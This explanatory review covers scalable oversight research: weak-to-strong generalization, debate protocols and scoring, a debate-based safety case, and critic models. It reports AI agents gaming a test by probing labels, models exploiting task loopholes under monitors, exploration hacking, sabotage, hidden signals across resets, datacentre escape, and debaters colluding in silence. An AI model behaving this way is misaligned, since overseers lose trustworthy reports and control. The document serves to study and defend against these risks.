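It seems odd that a model could beat the teacher it learns to imitate. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The student therefore improves on the teacher by at least as much as it fails to copy it.

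The proof is geometric. Every possible set of answers can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, where the student can reach only the points on a horizontal line. The truth is on this line, at (0, 0), and the teacher is at (3, 4). The student ends up at the point on the line closest to the teacher, which is (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the misfit is 4² = 16, and the student's squared error is 3² = 9. The student has dropped the part of the teacher's error that it couldn't represent and kept the rest. If the teacher were at (5, 0), the student would copy the whole error.

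Besides squared error, the theorem assumes that the student can learn the true function, that it finds the closest fit, and that the set of functions it can learn is convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training changes only a network's last layer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the gain to the expected misfit without requiring convexity.

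*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that stopping training early can keep a student from copying most of its teacher's mistakes, even when the student is flexible enough to copy all of them. The paper studies simple two-layer networks in which the teacher has limited width and the student is infinitely wide. The student learns the main pattern in the labels before it learns most of the teacher's mistakes. If it trains forever, it ends up with exactly the teacher's error.

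They also prove that early stopping can't reduce the student's error below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. So a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01 at best. For targets with a single level of complexity, a good stopping time achieves this rate of improvement. When the target mixes simple and complex patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) likewise found in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that when data is plentiful, students correct the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

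A shortage of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and is trained without early stopping. With a limited number of labelled examples, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and this can be enough for it to outperform the teacher.

None of these mechanisms requires the student to know anything beforehand, but *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that prior knowledge is essential for language models. In the paper's mathematical model, a student that starts from random settings fails even with correct labels. Pre-training on unlabelled data can put the student close enough to the truth for training on the teacher's labels to pull it closer. The proof guarantees this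 pull only while the student's distance from the truth is more than φ/μ, where φ is an upper limit on the teacher's bias and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull. A biased teacher can therefore help at first and then hold the student back.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pre-training went on.

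### Recovering almost the whole gap

Developers can also throw away labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. They trained the student only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct.

The table shows the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter student on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Its teacher had one billion parameters and scored 43.1%.

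| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% |
| Labels selected by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

The example also shows that the usual measure, performance gap recovered, can be high even when training achieves little. With randomly chosen labels, the student would score 83%, although the training added less than one point to its accuracy, because it was already far better than its teacher before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student.

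Training the trust function requires some correct answers, but they can come from a different test. In mathematics, the researchers trained it on easier problems and used it on harder ones. The teacher solved only 4.3% of the final test problems, but the student improved from 18.9% to 26.6%. Training on correct answers raised the student to 27.4%. Unfiltered labels already raised it to 26.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the filter. The trust function became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

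In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a student model of four billion parameters using a teacher of half a billion. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

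The 97% probably overstates the result on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could select methods that suited that test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, while the other worked for mathematics but failed on code. When they adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

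### Extrapolating from small models and simple games

The 14 models that Engels and colleagues list had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377. No two were 400 points apart, so the success rates at that gap come from extending the fitted lines. The researchers also assumed that the lines don't flatten beyond the models they tested. The estimates would be too high if Guards reached their limit first and too low if Houdinis did.

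Arena ratings may also partly reflect which style of answer people like. All the Guards were models, so we can't infer from the curves how large a gap a human overseer could handle.

Oversight skill doesn't always rise with general ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine models a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do at the theoretical optimum. The models scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the program, and some of the most advanced were among the worst. The correlation with capability was only 0.15, though nine models are too few to detect anything but a large effect. When the same models were told what to compare, they scored almost 100%, so the instructions mattered far more than general ability.

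In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), monitor models read the written reasoning of other models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch because their reasoning looked better. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger models were no better at hiding. Engels and colleagues had only prompted their models to deceive, and they say training models to deceive would be more realistic.

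Weak-to-strong experiments make a different assumption, that a strong model will find it as hard to copy a human's mistakes as a small model's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human errors easier to imitate. The students had also seen many examples of human-level work during pre-training, while a superhuman model may have no such examples of the work it is supposed to do.

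Results from full-scale use could test these extrapolations, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

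## Comparing methods and choosing which to scale up

Developers have no production results for debate, critiques and the other methods, so they have to choose between them by comparing small experiments. This is difficult because each result depends on how the experiment was set up, and the setups differ.

One of those choices is the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a protocol that fails with a small model as judge might still help a person. In that work, the gap in ability between judge and debaters was largest for human judges and open-source models, and smallest for proprietary models.

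Results also depend on the debate's rules. When Jiang and colleagues let the models change their positions, weak judges did much better than with standard debate, but this removed most of the protection against a dishonest model.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare debate with. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used open consultancy, in which a single model chooses which answer to defend, as the baseline for a set-up with a critic who was free to agree. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* accepted that this baseline seemed more realistic, but said the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The reply was that the experiment was meant to be collaborative. That design suits a developer who wants better grading of today's models, but a developer who fears that a model will lie learns little from it.

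### The reward for telling the truth

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that most debate experiments were wrong to measure how often the judge was right. Their example is an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct side on over 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so OpenTrust would make even a very weak judge over 90% accurate. Yet OpenTrust involves no oversight, and a model that started lying would receive just as much reward.

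Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol twice on the same question, once with the system defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Each time, the judge states a probability that the defended answer is right. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false),

where p_true and p_false are the judge's probabilities in the two runs. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. An ASD of zero means that lying pays as well as honesty, and a negative one means that it pays better. OpenTrust scores log(1) − log(1) = 0.

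Ranking protocols by ASD can reverse a ranking based on the judge's beliefs. Suppose that under protocol A the judge gives the defended answer 95% when it is true and 90% when it is false, while under protocol B the figures are 70% and 30%. If the system is honest on nine questions out of ten, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is 86.5% under A and 70% under B. But the ASD is only 0.05 under A, compared with 0.85 under B. Protocol A does better on the judge's beliefs because the system is usually honest, but training under A would give the system almost no reason to stay honest.

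When two copies of a model debate by speaking simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as "the system", so the ASD carries the same information as the judge's own score. In a consultancy the two measures differ, which is why comparisons based on accuracy depend heavily on how often the experimenter makes the consultant lie. The ASD doesn't require any assumption about how often the consultant lies.

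Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the model that argued was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek-V3. The Claude models argued both with and without a calculator, which the judge never had. The scores below use squared errors instead of logarithms, so the maximum is 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
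|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| "Propaganda": one argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Propaganda stands in for RLHF, and the judge deciding alone stands in for supervised learning on the judge's own answers. Consultancy did far worse than either. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. If so, experiments that used consultancy as their only baseline compared debate with a weak alternative. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was between 0.13 and 0.19, much smaller than its lead over consultancy. Extra turns made no difference, perhaps because the problems were simple.

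To see what might happen with more capable models, Sudhir and colleagues also calculated how much reward each system could expect. They assumed that it defends the true answer with probability

e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where a smaller β means that it follows its incentives more closely. With an ASD of 0.29, this probability is 57% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 0.1, so a small reward for honesty can be enough if training exploits it thoroughly. In debate, systems that could expect more reward also tended to have a higher ASD. The same was true of propaganda, so the trend doesn't single out debate, and with five systems it is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

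The benchmark relies on models that argue for whichever answer the prompt assigns them, but a model that has learned to deceive may lie much better than one following an instruction. The ASD is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues want future work to examine worst cases, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI system copy itself out of the developer's control.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a narrower test. Before deployment, a developer would audit whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This audit can't rank protocols, but it can help the developer identify an unsuitable pair of models.

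### Debaters who know the same things

Using two copies of one model as debaters is convenient, but one copy may have no knowledge that the other lacks. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model replaces the human rater. Young represents each model's knowledge as a subspace, like a flat sheet inside a space with many dimensions, and measures the difference between two models by the angles between their subspaces.

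If both debaters have learned from identical data, a method that uses a single AI system can reach the same optimum as debate. As the debaters' knowledge diverges, the advantage of debate grows at first with the square of the difference, and later in proportion to it.

Pythagoras' theorem gives a rough picture of how this can happen. Suppose one model's useful knowledge about a question is an arrow of length a, and the other model's private knowledge is an arrow of length b at right angles to it. Together they reach √(a² + b²), so the second model adds √(a² + b²) − a. This gain is almost nothing when b is much smaller than a, and nearly b when b is much larger. For example, when a is 10, doubling b from 1 to 2 quadruples the gain, but only from 0.05 to 0.20. When a is 1, doubling b from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the gain, from 9.05 to 19.02.

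This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which the critic helped even though the same Gemini model played both solver and critic. But Young compares the best results each method could reach, and without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' solver didn't stay at its best result because it learned to fool the judge. An opponent with the same knowledge can't supply new facts, but it can make such tricks less effective.

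Developers may therefore want different debaters for different purposes. They would choose models trained on different data if they wanted to give the judge more knowledge, but prover-estimator debate needs evenly matched sides.

### The debate safety case, claim by claim

A good benchmark score would be only one part of an argument that a system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write out the whole argument for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. They leave the evidence box blank where they have no evidence.

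The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. A separate copy of the model advises researchers but can't run code. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data.

| Claim | Part of the argument | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
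|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent plays the debate game well | Good debaters with realistic computing power exist | Theory | Theorems with strong assumptions |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Experiments | Some, in mathematics |
| 1 | The agent isn't avoiding better strategies | Theory and experiments | Neither |
| 2. The game rewards correct answers | Debate matches an exhaustive check | Theory | Theorems for stable arguments |
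| 2 | Human judgements are good enough | Experiments | Little |
| 2 | Small errors don't change the conclusion | Theory and experiments | Neither, for realistic questions |
| 3. Behaviour stays similar in deployment | Continued training corrects any drift | Experiments | A proposed design |
| 4. The deployment tolerates some errors | Serious harm takes many bad actions | Threat modelling and a calculation | A hypothetical case |

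The first claim is that the agent plays well. When its reward levels off, a developer learns only that training has stopped finding improvements. The agent might be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding some high-reward moves. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater, Alice, and continuing to train her opponent, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Another idea is to estimate how much reward a better search would find by taking many samples from a trusted model. They say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and call their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch".

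**Claim 2 is that the game rewards correct answers.** Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and puts each path through them to a simulated human judge. The case requires proving that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and showing that M's answers are true even after small changes to its inputs.

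M could be wrong even if every individual judgement is sensible. Alice might exploit an ambiguous term, as dishonest debaters did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination penalises this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. M could also miss truths that people know only from long experience, such as which research direction is promising. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. Developers can check judges' answers against known ones in mathematics, but judges who are reliable there may not be reliable in other research.

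The box for stability, the condition that small errors don't change the conclusion, is empty. To fill it, experiments need to look for stable arguments whose sub-claims the honest debater knows how to answer. Finding a stable argument for every question isn't enough. In a comment on prover-estimator debate, Irving pointed out that anyone can rewrite a problem using polynomials over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), which always produces enough independent evidence to make the argument stable.

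Claim 3 is that the agent's behaviour stays similar after deployment. The debaters continue to argue about every action the agent takes, and the developer regularly retrains it with the same reward. The finished paper also has to pass a series of separate debates. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of surviving each debate, it would survive ten in a row about once in ten million attempts. But if it exploits a systematic human error, it may survive all ten.

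**The fourth claim is that the deployment tolerates errors.** Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as the worst action available and ask how many such actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes five, and the agent performs 1,000 actions before the reset. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. At a rate of 1%, it is about 97%. If errors came in bursts of ten, even the lower rate would allow sabotage in about one run in ten. A developer therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

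The runs also have to be isolated from one another, or bad actions could add up across resets. If a debate transcript contained a hidden signal of the kind Holland and colleagues describe, and a later run could read it, resetting the datacentre would offer less protection than the sketch assumes.

Claims 3 and 4 fail when a few errors can do great harm, because there is no time to retrain. Buhl and colleagues hope that in such cases developers could run debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think that early systems could do useful alignment research in settings where individual errors matter less. They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

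*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different concern, that alignment researchers have tended to write safety cases after development, to justify deployment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it specifies how to train the system and what to do after deployment, but it covers only one of its three threats in detail. The other two are malicious code in the agent's output and the agent escaping from the datacentre.

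### What developers have scaled up

Developers have taken critics further than any other part of this work. OpenAI's 2022 work on self-critiquing models found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. It also found signs that models could detect flaws they didn't describe, much like the honest debaters who could not explain what was wrong with an argument.

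McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a critic model to review computer code. On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent ones.

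In November 2025, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek added a second layer of criticism in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. One model, the verifier, lists a proof's problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The developers first rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but it could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while listing problems that didn't exist.

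They closed it with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. After training with this extra reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof writer. The final system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

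The design resembles a short debate, with one model making a claim, another objecting, and a third examining the objection. It also deals with a problem that Kenton and colleagues encountered, where a critic benefits from making false accusations. But Shao and colleagues arrived at the design by finding a loophole in their own reward, not because a theorem favoured it. They also didn't make the models compete in a zero-sum game, which the theorems about debate rely on.

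Theory had a clearer influence on Kenton and colleagues, who set out to test debate as a training method. Their experiment included an opposing debater but no recursion, so it doesn't test the newer protocols for obfuscated arguments. So far, the general idea of having a second model look for flaws has shaped practice more than the theorems about which kinds of debate are safe. Mathematics and code are also where developers can most easily notice when a critic is wrong.

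### Do toy assumptions describe neural networks?

Theorists usually model an AI system as able to do more computation than the judge. Lechner and colleagues think its advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, so they want research on oversight to centre on learning. If they are right, theorems about long computations may not address the main advantage AI systems have over judges. For example, a model that has seen millions of medical records might recognise a disease correctly without having any chain of steps to show a judge.

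Buhl and colleagues list nearly the same problem among the weaknesses of their case. They add that turning such hunches into arguments might require very large argument trees, which would make training slow even if a good strategy exists.

A simple model is still useful for ruling protocols out. If a liar can beat a protocol in a setting with a perfect judge and clear rules, the protocol is unlikely to work in a messier one. Obfuscated arguments, for example, can be constructed in a few lines of logic, and people also produced them in ordinary English. But when a protocol passes in the simple model, developers still have to find out whether the model's assumptions hold for their systems. Nobody has done this for the assumptions about stability and exploration.

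### Are current models too weak to show the obstacles?

An experiment can also miss a problem because its debaters aren't good enough to cause it. Irving makes this complaint about the experiments since 2020. Buhl and colleagues add that most debate experiments have used the same collection of stories and have tested protocols with very little recursion.

Researchers can weaken the judge instead of waiting for stronger debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did, or use people as debaters. These approaches work when researchers already know what they are looking for, but they are much less likely to reveal an obstacle that first appears in systems far more capable than people. Researchers need a theory to anticipate such obstacles.

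Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. They also want to know whether debate training reduces scheming or deception, since so far they have shown only that it keeps a judge's verdicts useful for longer. An experiment on social science studies would be more relevant to the first question than another on competition mathematics, but researchers would need experts to establish which studies were sound.

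### Partial success and false confidence

The safety case shows why a developer should not conclude from the theorems and the encouraging experiments that oversight is nearly solved. Even if a developer were 90% sure of each of the four claims and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. For some parts of the argument, no one has grounds for confidence near 90%.

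To make the gaps visible, Buhl and colleagues include "defeaters" in their diagram, which are possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence, and recommend that a real safety case state probabilities. They also suggest combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour or an understanding of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument doesn't necessarily invalidate the whole case. Showing the gaps helps a reader who wants to find the weak points, but a company under competitive pressure could still accept a weak case, and a well-organised diagram might make such a case look stronger.

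### Errors in automated alignment research

AI agents may soon do much of the work of filling these gaps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, in which human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about a system's safety. Agents could make systematic errors in such judgements without anyone noticing. Someone could also combine individual results incorrectly, and either mistake could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system.

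Suppose ten studies by AI agents conclude that a protocol is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. If the agents are all copies of a model with the same misconception, that chance could be as high as 10%, and a reader who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident that the protocol is safe.

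The paper describes two ways to train agents for fuzzy work. Developers can train them on similar tasks that are easier to supervise and hope the good performance carries over. They need to predict whether it will, because they can't measure performance on the tasks they care about. Alternatively, developers can improve the reward through scalable oversight, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can judge. This second option is circular if the agents are also working out which oversight methods are reliable.

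Formal proofs only partly help, since someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the obstacle that matters. Buhl and colleagues think people should keep working on oversight even if companies plan to automate alignment research, because people who understand it will be better able to evaluate the solutions that AI systems propose. This is a reason for people to do some of the work themselves now, before there are more results than they can read.

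### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the danger of superintelligent AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026), and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss how Resolution's work is supposed to help, and then scalable oversight in depth.

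Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can achieve, so it could be true even if a safe protocol exists. Someone would have to find the protocol, recognise that it works and persuade companies to pay for it. Irving's own remarks about unproven methods and racing companies support part of this, but he treats the obstacles as research problems that people can identify and solve one at a time.

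Yudkowsky had given more specific reasons for pessimism in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people can't tell whether a superintelligent system's plan will have good consequences by inspecting it. He also argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate when people try to play them off against each other. In a debate, this would mean that Bob notices the flaw in Alice's argument and keeps quiet.

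Debate theorists can answer the first argument because their protocols never require the judge to assess the whole plan. Their answer to the second is less complete. Bob loses reward whenever he stays silent about a flaw he could demonstrate, so training should teach him to speak up, provided that he sometimes does so. If he never does, he is exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, have no guarantee against that. They are optimistic that researchers can find one, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings. A reliable way to detect strategies that a model is avoiding would greatly weaken Yudkowsky's argument about coordination, but it would not address his doubts about institutions.
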